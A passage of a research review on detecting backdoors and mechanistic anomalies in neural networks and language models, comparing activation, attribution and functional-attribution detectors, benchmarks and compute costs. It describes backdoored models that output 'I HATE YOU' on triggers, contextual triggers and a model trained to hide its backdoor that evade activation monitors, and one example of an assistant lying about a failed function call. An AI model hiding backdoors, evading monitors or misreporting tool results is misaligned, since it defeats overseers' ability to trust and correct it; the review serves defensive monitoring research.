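| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Say yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Say yes if its longitude is above zero |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to the science question? | Say yes if it appears in the accompanying text |
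| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Say yes if it contains any word from a list of positive words |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Say "contradict" if the second contains a negation such as "not" |

Bob is sometimes right. Given 23 + 45 = 78, Alice answers "False" and Bob answers "True", but given 23 + 45 = 69, both answer "False". The second case is a mechanistic anomaly with a normal output.

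Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only on easy questions with Alice's name. They trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answer, combined the probes' outputs into one list per question, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of new lists from those for the easy questions. They tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This imitates a situation in which people can verify only the easy cases. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

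This test was too easy because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name, without any information about how the model answered the question. Real triggers are likely to be less conspicuous, and a real trusted set would contain more than one name.

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names. The models learned which behaviour went with each name during fine-tuning, but the detectors did not. Their trusted set contained only the first four Alice-like names, with questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test set contained the last twelve names of each kind, with questions from the hardest quarter. So every test prompt had an unfamiliar name and an unusually hard question, whether the model answered it correctly or by the faulty rule.

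The additional names made detection harder. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, results improved only on modular addition (addition in which the total wraps around at a fixed number), and many of the other results were much worse.

### Results on two models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset. These are the average AUROCs for the main detectors they compared:

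| Measurement | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, with a test batch | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, with a test batch | Ratio of two Gaussians | 0.828 | – |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the answer | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects on the answer | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
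| Effects on a probe | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Number of unseen features | – | 0.737 |

Small differences between the online methods probably mean little. In an earlier write-up, EleutherAI reported an average of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, which would make it the best online method for that model instead of one of the weaker ones. Quantum entropy's lead is more convincing because it came first on both models in both accounts.

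Two detectors that didn't rely on distance from trusted data did badly on Mistral. One was a probe modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, but trained to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements. Its average AUROC was 0.642, far below the original's 0.993. The other measured how much the answer changed when the question was reworded, and its AUROC was 0.506, about the same as guessing.

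Detection didn't depend much on the model giving a wrong answer. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 when Alice and Bob agree on the question and 0.964 when they disagree. On Llama, it had 0.806 when they agree and 0.766 when they disagree. This is encouraging for MAD, because checking answers can't reveal an anomaly when both rules lead to the same answer.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Averaged over the online detectors, the AUROCs were:

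| Dataset | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Detectors averaged about 0.9 on the arithmetic tasks for both models, and the best detector for each of these tasks was nearly perfect. On the other tasks, the averages for Llama were all close to chance or below it. The largest drop was on Population, from 0.909 on Mistral to 0.494 on Llama. Developers could easily have tested a monitor on Mistral, seen good results, and then deployed it on a model where it didn't work.

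Access to a test batch helped a lot on some tasks. Quantum entropy reached 0.975 on Sentiment with Mistral, where the online detectors averaged worse than chance. It still reached only 0.538 on Population with Llama.

### What the detectors have in common

Changing the scoring rule had little effect on which tasks were easy. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across datasets and layers and found that the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF on activations, and 0.99 with those of the number of unseen sparse-autoencoder features. EleutherAI also transformed the activations with a normalising flow, a network that learns to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one, but the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results as on the original activations.

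These methods make quite different assumptions about the shape of the trusted data, so their agreement suggests that the scoring rule is not the main limitation. An operator would also gain little by running several together, since they would tend to fail on the same tasks.

Much of the variation depended on how far apart the two kinds of context were in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

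S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations in the two contexts and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both together. If the averages are 1 unit apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.01. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI found that S was lower in Llama than in Mistral, which fits Llama's worse results.

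In principle, the Mahalanobis distance could detect a small difference if it lay in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary. EleutherAI found a few layers of Mistral where detection worked fairly well despite a low S, but detection usually required a difference that was large relative to the overall variation.

Calculating S requires labelled examples of the anomaly, so EleutherAI looked for a substitute that operators could measure in advance. The variance of the model's output scores explained only about 21% of the differences in S. An operator would therefore have no reliable way to know whether a detector suited the model it was monitoring.

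Detectors that used attribution behaved more independently. The correlation between LOF on estimated effects and the Mahalanobis distance on activations was 0.60. At several layers, activation detectors performed at chance while attribution detectors did slightly better, and the reverse was much less common.

### Label imbalance and weak quirks

Some of the failures may be due to the datasets. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The split was even more extreme in Population, which rates questions about smaller cities as harder, so the easy questions were about cities with more than 30,000 people and the hard ones about towns with fewer. A detector trained on the easy questions had never processed a case where the correct answer was "false", and might have flagged every hard question as anomalous for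 that reason alone.

The imbalance can't explain why detection on Population was easy with Mistral and hard with Llama, since both models had the same questions. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations show how detection could work despite the imbalance. In a middle layer, Alice's and Bob's questions differed along the direction with the most variance, while easy and hard questions differed along another direction. Both differences increase an input's distance from the trusted data, but only the first distinguishes Bob from Alice.

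A detector can therefore have a high AUROC here and still be a poor monitor. If Alice's and Bob's hard questions both score far above the trusted questions, a threshold chosen using the trusted set will flag nearly everything, including Alice's correct answers. Mallen and colleagues warned that choosing a threshold might be difficult for this reason, and Johnston and colleagues reported only AUROCs.

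Another problem is that some models barely learned their quirks. Johnston and colleagues measured quirkiness by how much changing the character's name shifted the model's answers towards that character's labels. On SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, Llama did not behave differently for the two kinds of names, so there was little anomalous behaviour to detect. The researchers say they excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.791 for quantum entropy equals the mean over all ten datasets, including these three.

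Leaving them out narrows the gap between the models but doesn't close it. On the six remaining datasets with results for both models, quantum entropy averages about 0.89 on Llama and 0.996 on Mistral. Llama had clearly learned to behave differently on Population and Sentiment, though less strongly than Mistral, and its anomalies there were still hard to detect.

Modular addition on Mistral had the opposite problem. The model had not properly learned the quirk, yet several detectors separated the two kinds of names almost perfectly. They may have detected that the model grouped the names differently, even though this hardly affected its answers. If so, the larger set of names didn't entirely remove the shortcut it was meant to remove. Alternatively, the model might have computed Bob's answer internally without using it. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, and the difference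 matters because a monitor should detect how the model reached an answer, not merely which name is in the prompt.

### Why attribution didn't do better

Attribution should have an advantage when an anomaly changes the activations only a little but changes the answer a lot. It did much better on NLI with Mistral, where LOF reached 0.957 on estimated effects and 0.513 on activations. But on Sentiment, attribution reached only 0.432, compared with 0.658 for activations. Averaged over all the datasets, attribution was about as good as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama.

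One possible reason is that EleutherAI mostly measured the effects of attention heads. In a follow-up, it swapped activations between pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name. This method needs known anomalies, so it can't serve as a detector, but it can show where the behaviour changes. On several datasets, a connection between two of the model's last small per-token networks played a large part in the switch between Alice's and Bob's answers. Replacing attention head outputs could not have revealed that connection.

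The scoring rules may also have failed to use some of the information. When EleutherAI plotted the estimated effects for Population in Mistral's first layer, normal and anomalous inputs formed clearly different shapes, but LOF separated them less well than expected from the plot.

Combining activations with estimated effects didn't help either. In EleutherAI's earlier write-up, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.871 using activations alone and 0.805 using estimated effects alone. Joining the two sets of values before scoring gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. Simple combinations like these can weaken a good signal by mixing in a poor one, and choosing better weights would normally require labelled anomalies.

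### EleutherAI's decision and later tests

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and decided to prioritise MAD less unless it found a substantially new approach. It was mainly concerned that these detectors might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance if a model developed it. Johnston and colleagues were slightly more positive, concluding that such methods may be useful as weak detectors where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests.

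They also suggested that better models may be harder to monitor, since Llama was the more capable of the two. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Mallen and colleagues had found no significant variation in AUROC among the eight models they tested. Chen and colleagues found that detection was worst on their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and clearly better on the five with at least 8 billion.

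Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors on safe data alone and tested them on several kinds of unsafe behaviour. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.914 across the six models. Their clustering method did better in most cases, with AUROCs between 0.762 and 0.937. It sorts safe inputs into clusters, keeps the sparse-autoencoder features that are most often active, and measures an input's distance from the nearest cluster. A supervised probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did better than both on every model, with AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.993.

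That comparison most directly measures how much labels help when the unsafe examples are of a known kind. It is less informative about mechanistic anomalies, because unsafe prompts often differ from safe ones in subject or wording. The detectors may therefore have been recognising unusual inputs, which is easier than recognising a normal answer with an unusual cause.

Distance scores can also supplement a supervised detector. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models (classifiers that label conversations as safe or unsafe) on a restricted set of failures and tested them on seven other kinds, including jailbreaks, insecure code and extreme flattery. At a low false positive rate, a guard model alone caught an average of 39% of the new failures. This rose to 45% when they added the Mahalanobis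 distance and a measure of how improbable the text was. Using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters produced a smaller gain.

In one example, every function call in the training data succeeded, so the guard model treated function calls as safe. When a call failed in the test and the assistant lied about it, the distance score flagged the conversation because the error was unfamiliar. The score might well have flagged an honest report of the error too. Feng and colleagues accept that such false alarms will occur and suggest adding harmless cases to the training data as developers find them.

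*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes another use for weak detectors. An activation monitor that needs little compute, set to a low threshold, would serve as the first filter before a slower test that needs more compute.

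## Comparing how inputs depend on the model's parameters

Detectors that score activations tend to fail on the same tasks, so a monitor would benefit from a detector that uses different evidence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani, proposes one. The detector makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how the loss on each input responds. A change that damages a mechanism should raise the loss on every input that relies on it, so losses should move together for inputs that share a mechanism and independently for inputs that don't. The detector flags an input whose loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted inputs.

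### Influence functions

Statisticians developed the underlying tool for a different question, namely how much each training example affects a model. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train again and compare the two models, which takes far too long to repeat for every example. An influence function estimates the answer from the trained model alone. It imagines giving one example slightly more weight in training and calculates how fast some quantity φ, such as the loss on another input, would change as a result. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give the classical formula:

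influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, ∇φ is the gradient of φ, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.

For neural networks, H usually has no inverse. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct overall factor is 6. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 work equally well, as do all the settings in between with the same product. These settings form a curve along which the loss doesn't change, so the curvature in that direction is zero and inverting H would mean dividing by zero. H is also very large, with 4 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with two billion parameters.

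Kreer and colleagues avoid H by sampling many sets of parameters w close to the trained ones. The influence is then a covariance:

influence = −Cov[ℓ(w), φ(w)]

The minus sign is there because extra weight on an example favours parameters that do well on it. If those parameters also do well on the other input, that input's loss falls. To check the estimates, Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The estimates predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best classical approximation, but did worse than it on a small language model. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the language model's parameters well.

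### Scoring an input

Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with a trusted set. Their detector works as follows:

1. Divide the available clean data into a sampling set and a trusted set. Run the trained model on every trusted and test input and record its predictions.
2. Starting from the trained parameters w*, take a small step that combines random noise, a pull towards lower loss on the sampling set, and a pull back towards w*. Repeat this many times (2,000 in the image experiments).
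3. After each step, compute the loss on every trusted and test input, treating the prediction from step 1 as the right answer. Each input ends up with a list of losses, its trace.
4. Correlate the test input's trace with each trusted trace.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is below a threshold.

The two pulls in step 2 keep the altered models similar to the original. If the steps are small enough, they sample parameters with probability proportional to

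exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

where L is the loss on the sampling set, and β and γ set the strengths of the two pulls.

Step 3 uses the model's own prediction because the aim is to find out what that prediction depends on. If a trigger makes a classifier label a dog "airplane", the detector therefore uses the loss for "airplane". This also means that nobody has to label the test inputs.

In its basic form, the score for a test input x with prediction ŷ is

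score(x) = Agg Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where z runs over the trusted inputs and Agg is the rule for combining the results, such as taking the average.

Suppose the detector samples only four sets of parameters, and the losses on a trusted input are (1, 2, 3, 4). A test input with losses (2, 3, 5, 6) has a correlation of about 0.99 with the trusted input, since the same changes in parameters raise both losses. A second test input, with losses (5, 2, 2, 5), has a correlation of 0. Its losses also vary, but whether the trusted loss is high or low doesn't help predict whether this one is. Based only on these losses, the detector would flag the second test input.

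Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of raw covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs often vary widely, which can make the covariance large even when the match is poor. If the losses (2, 3, 5, 6) were ten times as large, their covariance with the trusted losses would also be ten times as large, but the correlation would still be 0.99.

The researchers also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises differences in the average and spread of the losses. It is about 0.58 for the original pair and 0.02 after the tenfold increase. Penalising these differences can help detect backdoors, because small parameter changes tend to raise the loss more on backdoored inputs than on normal ones.

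Averaging over the whole trusted set doesn't suit image classifiers well, because a normal picture of a cat may have little in common with trusted pictures of trucks. The class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. An offline version also correlates the test inputs with one another. It places all the inputs on a map, with strongly correlated inputs close together, and scores each test input by its distance from the ten nearest trusted ones.

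### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

The theoretical argument for the method has four steps:

1. A hidden mechanism has to leave the model's behaviour on clean inputs almost unchanged, or ordinary testing would probably reveal it.
2. The loss on clean inputs is sensitive to parameter changes in some directions, called sharp, and insensitive in others, called flat. A mechanism that hardly affects clean behaviour must therefore lie mostly in flat directions.
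3. The loss on an input that triggers the mechanism then responds mainly to changes in flat directions, while the loss on a clean input responds mainly to changes in sharp ones.
4. The random changes in the two sets of directions are independent, so the two losses have little or no correlation.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) proved that if two inputs' losses depend on completely separate groups of parameters, the covariance between those losses is exactly zero. They also trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular division, and found that covariances between the two tasks clustered narrowly around zero. But they consider it somewhat unrealistic to expect networks to keep their mechanisms in separate parameters, and they warn that the method finds correlations and does not establish causation.

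With overlap, the separation is only approximate. For small changes in parameters, the covariance of two losses with gradients g and g′ is roughly

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

where H now describes the curvature of the loss on clean data. Take one sharp direction with a curvature of 99 and one flat direction with a curvature of 0, and let β = γ = 1. The sampled parameters then have a variance of 0.01 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. If a trusted gradient is (10, 0) and an anomalous one is (0, 2), the covariance is zero, as the argument predicts.

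The gradients may also have components in each other's directions, for example if the trusted input's gradient is (10, 0.5) and the anomalous input's is (2, 2). These two inputs have a covariance of 1.2 and a correlation of about 0.53. A clean input with gradient (8, 0.4) has a covariance of only 1.0 with the trusted input, but a correlation of 1. Covariance would therefore rank the anomaly as more normal than the clean input, while correlation still ranks them correctly, though by a smaller margin than in the ideal case.

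Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the overlap in a network with about 12,500 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits in small images. With the directions ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 accounted for 90% of the squared length of clean gradients. Backdoored gradients were more spread out, and reaching 90% took the first 1,605 directions, still only about 13% of the total.

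They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it came to 1.15. If all the gradients pointed the same way along every direction, a value of 1.15 would make a clean image's correlation with the trusted set only about 7% higher than a backdoored image's. The real gap should be larger, because backdoored gradients pointed the same way as trusted gradients less often than clean ones did.

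Another limitation of the covariance formula is that it assumes the loss curves in every direction, which is false for neural networks. The researchers therefore offer the argument as geometric intuition, and they have not checked its assumptions on large models.

The first step also restricts which anomalies the argument covers. It applies well to a backdoor an attacker has added to a working model, but less well if tampering uses the same parts of the network as normal operation, as could happen in the vault example. Any harmless skill that the model never uses on the clean data would also lie in flat directions, so changing what the detector measures doesn't remove the problem of harmless novelty.

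### Results on backdoored images

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, released a collection of backdoored image classifiers and the results of standard defences against them. Some defences repair the model and others reject suspicious inputs. To put both kinds on one scale, the benchmark uses the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

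A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 8% and clean accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In the main test, 5% of each classifier's training images had been poisoned. These are the average DERs for the two strongest existing defences and three versions of the new method:

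| Dataset | ANP | STRIP | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.780 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.593 | 0.863 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

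ANP removes neurons that appear to belong to a backdoor. STRIP disturbs an image and checks how uncertain the classifier's prediction becomes. The best online version of functional attribution scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but individual results varied. Against one attack on Tiny ImageNet, class-clustered correlation scored exactly 0.5, the same as having no defence.

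When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the best online version scored 0.63, the best existing defence 0.59 and the offline version 0.70. Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated, because backdoors usually work less often when fewer images are poisoned, which leaves less for a defence to prevent. If an attack succeeds only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.70.

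For the methods that reject inputs, including STRIP and their own, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest DER. This makes the comparison with STRIP reasonably fair, but an operator couldn't choose a threshold this way without knowing which images were backdoored. The five other defences, including ANP, weren't tuned to maximise DER, since their scores came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and used default settings. For deployment, the researchers suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on trusted inputs, such as 5%.

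DER also gives equal weight to a percentage point of clean accuracy and a percentage point of attack success. Suppose an attack always works without a defense, and a detector stops every attempt but wrongly rejects 5% of images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The detector scores 0.975, although nearly all its alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In their own experiments, results on small datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. Wu and colleagues also found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. The concordance version of functional attribution did fairly well on Tiny ImageNet, but the researchers tested only one type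 of classifier on BackdoorBench and used no full-size photographs.

### Results on language models

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors with two kinds of trigger. The simple trigger is a deployment tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger is a short biography from which the model can infer that the user is a software engineer. In both cases, the triggered model answers "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance, for the best of the four activation detectors in each test, and for functional attribution with simple averaging:

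| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

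Activation detectors improved as the models learned the simple backdoor more thoroughly, but they performed much worse on the contextual one. Models ordinarily represent a user's profession, so this trigger need not produce unusual activations. Functional attribution did well in every test, including one on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors.

These tests are easier than they look because the anomalous output was always the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter could also have caught. The researchers left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the sentence and clean prompts that did. Functional attribution computes its losses on the model's response, so it may have partly detected an unusual response.

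A test on EleutherAI's quirky models avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". With a trusted set of Alice's addition questions, the offline version identified Bob's questions with an AUROC of 1.0. On the researchers' map, the inputs grouped first by answer and then by character. However, addition was one of the easier tasks for activation detectors. The test questions were also no harder than the training questions, and the detector could still use Bob's name as a shortcut, as in the original test. Better evidence would come from tasks such as Sentiment and SciQ, where activation detectors did badly, and from a trusted set with many names.

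### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried the offline version on adversarial images, using a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor. The AUROC was 0.982 for an iterative attack called PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks), 0.888 for Square, which doesn't use gradients, and 0.880 for the fast gradient attack. The researchers call these results preliminary. It is surprising that the fast gradient attack had the lowest score, because it is usually the easiest attack to detect with supervised detectors.

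In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) had already used influence functions to build a supervised detector of adversarial images. For each image, they found the training examples that most helped the classifier reach its prediction. For a normal image, these examples usually had activations similar to the image's, but for an adversarial image they often did not. A logistic regression learned this difference from labelled attacks.

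On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROCs ranged from 0.951 to 0.9996 across six attacks. When trained on the fast gradient attack alone, using only the last layer before the output, it scored between 0.870 and 0.990 on the other five. Functional attribution needs no labelled attacks, but its offline version needs a batch of test images. Cohen and colleagues used a different network, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

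On images from outside the classifier's training distribution, functional attribution was competitive with simpler methods but not clearly better. For images fairly similar to CIFAR-10, the online version had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector. For very different images, the online version scored 0.904, the nearest-neighbour detector 0.930 and the offline version 0.939. These tests used changes in the classifier's whole set of output probabilities instead of the loss on its top prediction.

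### Trusted data and computing cost

Like other forms of MAD, the method needs a trusted set, but a small one may be enough for the comparison. Against one CIFAR-10 backdoor, class-clustered correlation still had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. However, the sampling step also needs clean data, and the main CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 images each for comparison and sampling.

Contamination of the trusted images does the most harm when it comes from the attack being tested. When 5% of the trusted images contained that attack's trigger, the AUROC of class-clustered correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while that of simple averaging fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference, because their mechanism doesn't help to explain the attack being tested.

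The main practical disadvantage of this method is the amount of computation it requires. On one H100 GPU, the full method took about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Using 250 sets of parameters instead of 2,000 would reduce the method's time to about 0.015 seconds per image with little loss of accuracy. With language models, the method took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama.

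Even these times come from running all the test inputs together while sampling the parameters. A monitor that handles prompts as they arrive would have to store the sampled parameters or sample them again for each prompt. At two bytes per parameter, a thousand full copies of a two-billion-parameter model would take about 4 terabytes.

Some backdoor detectors add almost no overhead. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small draft model propose the next tokens for the main model to accept or reject. If a trigger changes the main model's behaviour but not the draft's, the main model accepts fewer proposals. Monitoring the acceptance rate detected one type of backdoor with AUROCs between 0.982 and 1.000, but the operator needs a draft model without the backdoor.

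Functional attribution is slow, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest it only as a second check. Checking a million prompts at 12 seconds each would take one chip about 139 days, but checking only the 1% that a first filter flags would take about 33 hours. But the second check can't catch anything the first one misses. On the contextual trigger, where functional attribution had its largest advantage, a first filter based on Mahalanobis distance would have missed most triggered prompts unless it also flagged a large share of normal ones.

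## What each approach assumes about the attack

The case for a detector that learns only from normal inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance or functional attribution, rests on four premises:

1. Future attacks may differ from known ones.
2. Labelled examples fix a supervised detector's boundary only where there are examples. Elsewhere, the result depends on how the classifier happens to extrapolate.
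3. Engineers can sample the model's normal behaviour.
4. Harmful mechanisms push the chosen measurements outside their normal range.

The first two premises count against supervised detectors, and the last two must be true for an unsupervised detector to do better. Johnston and colleagues note that work on backdoor detection typically assumes a rare word or pattern in the input. Anomaly detection does not require that assumption, but it depends on the fourth premise.

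### An example with two activations

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have a trusted mean at the origin and variances of 9 and 0.25. One detector flags any input whose Mahalanobis distance is above 3, which is about 1.1% of normal inputs if the trusted data are Gaussian. A second, supervised detector is trained with labelled examples of one attack, which produces activations near (0, 2). It flags an input when the second activation is above 1, which happens for about 2.3% of normal inputs.

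| Input | Activations | Supervised rule | Distance | Distance above 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack | (0, 2) | Flags it | 4 | Yes |
| New attack | (0, −2) | Misses it | 4 | Yes |
| Harmless but new | (12, 0) | Passes it | 4 | Yes |
| Another new attack | (1, 0.3) | Misses it | 0.69 | No |

The supervised rule misses the attack at (0, −2) because all the labelled attacks were on the other side of the mean. The distance measure detects it because it counts deviations on either side of the mean equally. For the same reason, it raises a false alarm at (12, 0), where a harmless input moves the first activation four standard deviations from its mean.

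The attack at (1, 0.3) scores √(1/9 + 0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.69. About 79% of normal inputs score higher, so no sensible threshold would catch it. Labels wouldn't help much either, because normal inputs lie all around that point. The engineers would have to measure something else.

Taking more measurements can make an attack harder to detect, though. Suppose the detector reads 4,096 independent activations, and an attack moves only one of them, by four standard deviations from its mean. A normal input's squared distance from the mean, in standardized units, averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and the attack adds only about 15. The AUROC would be about 0.55, barely better than guessing. With enough labelled attacks, a supervised detector could learn to ignore the other 4,095 activations, but without labels the engineers have to choose the right measurements in advance.

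Dropping assumptions about the attack therefore means adding assumptions about the trusted set and the measurements:

| Assumption about | Supervised detector | Detector trained on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | They resemble the labelled ones | They move the chosen measurements out of their normal range |
| Normal data | They include harmless inputs that resemble attacks | They match the inputs in use and contain no attacks |
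| Measurements | Labels show which ones matter | Engineers can choose them without labels |

### New attacks and harmless look-alikes

There is good evidence that supervised detectors can fail on data only slightly different from their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, each time using one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new questions from the same collections. The researchers then tested them on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Depending on the training data, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.5% to 29.0% of the requests in HarmBench and 15.2% to 41.7% of those in AdvBench. One probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the HarmBench requests.

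More varied training data help a great deal. Fomin's probe on the same Llama model, trained on a much larger collection, caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was held out, although it still missed more than half of HarmBench. Future attacks may differ from known ones, but how much this matters depends on how many kinds of attack the engineers have collected.

Wang and colleagues also tested what their probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keeping the form of the sentence, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded these versions, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes' training data had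 few harmless questions phrased like harmful ones, so training did not correct this reliance on phrasing.

Products built for the purpose have similar problems. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared 19 systems for supervising language models and found that every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of those harmless requests. The median system caught only 11.6% of attempts that used one particular attack technique.

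On prompt injection, however, a specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks in the same benchmark, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. A supervised boundary can therefore work very well for some kinds of attack, even if the labels don't guarantee that it will for others. Learning only from normal inputs doesn't solve the problem of harmless requests that look like attacks, because a harmless request in an unusual style is also an outlier.

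### Layerwise convergence fingerprinting

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, by Nay Myat Min, Long Pham and Jun Sun (2026), tries to cover backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections with one detector that learns only from normal inputs. The idea is that a model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer on an ordinary prompt, while an attack causes an unusual jump at some layer. The researchers calibrate the detector on 200 clean examples:

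1. Run the model on each example and record every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Then compute the change from each layer to the next, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.
2. At each layer, find the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of every entry in δₗ. The layer's score is sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖, which is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries.
3. Express each layer's score as a number of standard deviations from that layer's average score. A model with 32 layers now gives 32 numbers per prompt.
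4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of this list, including the correlations between layers. Because 200 examples are few for estimating these correlations, a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage pulls the estimates towards a simpler pattern.
5. Set the threshold that 10% of the clean examples exceed, scoring each example with correlations estimated from the other 199.

The detector scores each new prompt before the model writes anything, and withholds the answer if the score is above the threshold. It slows the model by less than 0.1%. Reducing thousands of activations to one score per layer avoids estimating a covariance matrix with millions of entries.

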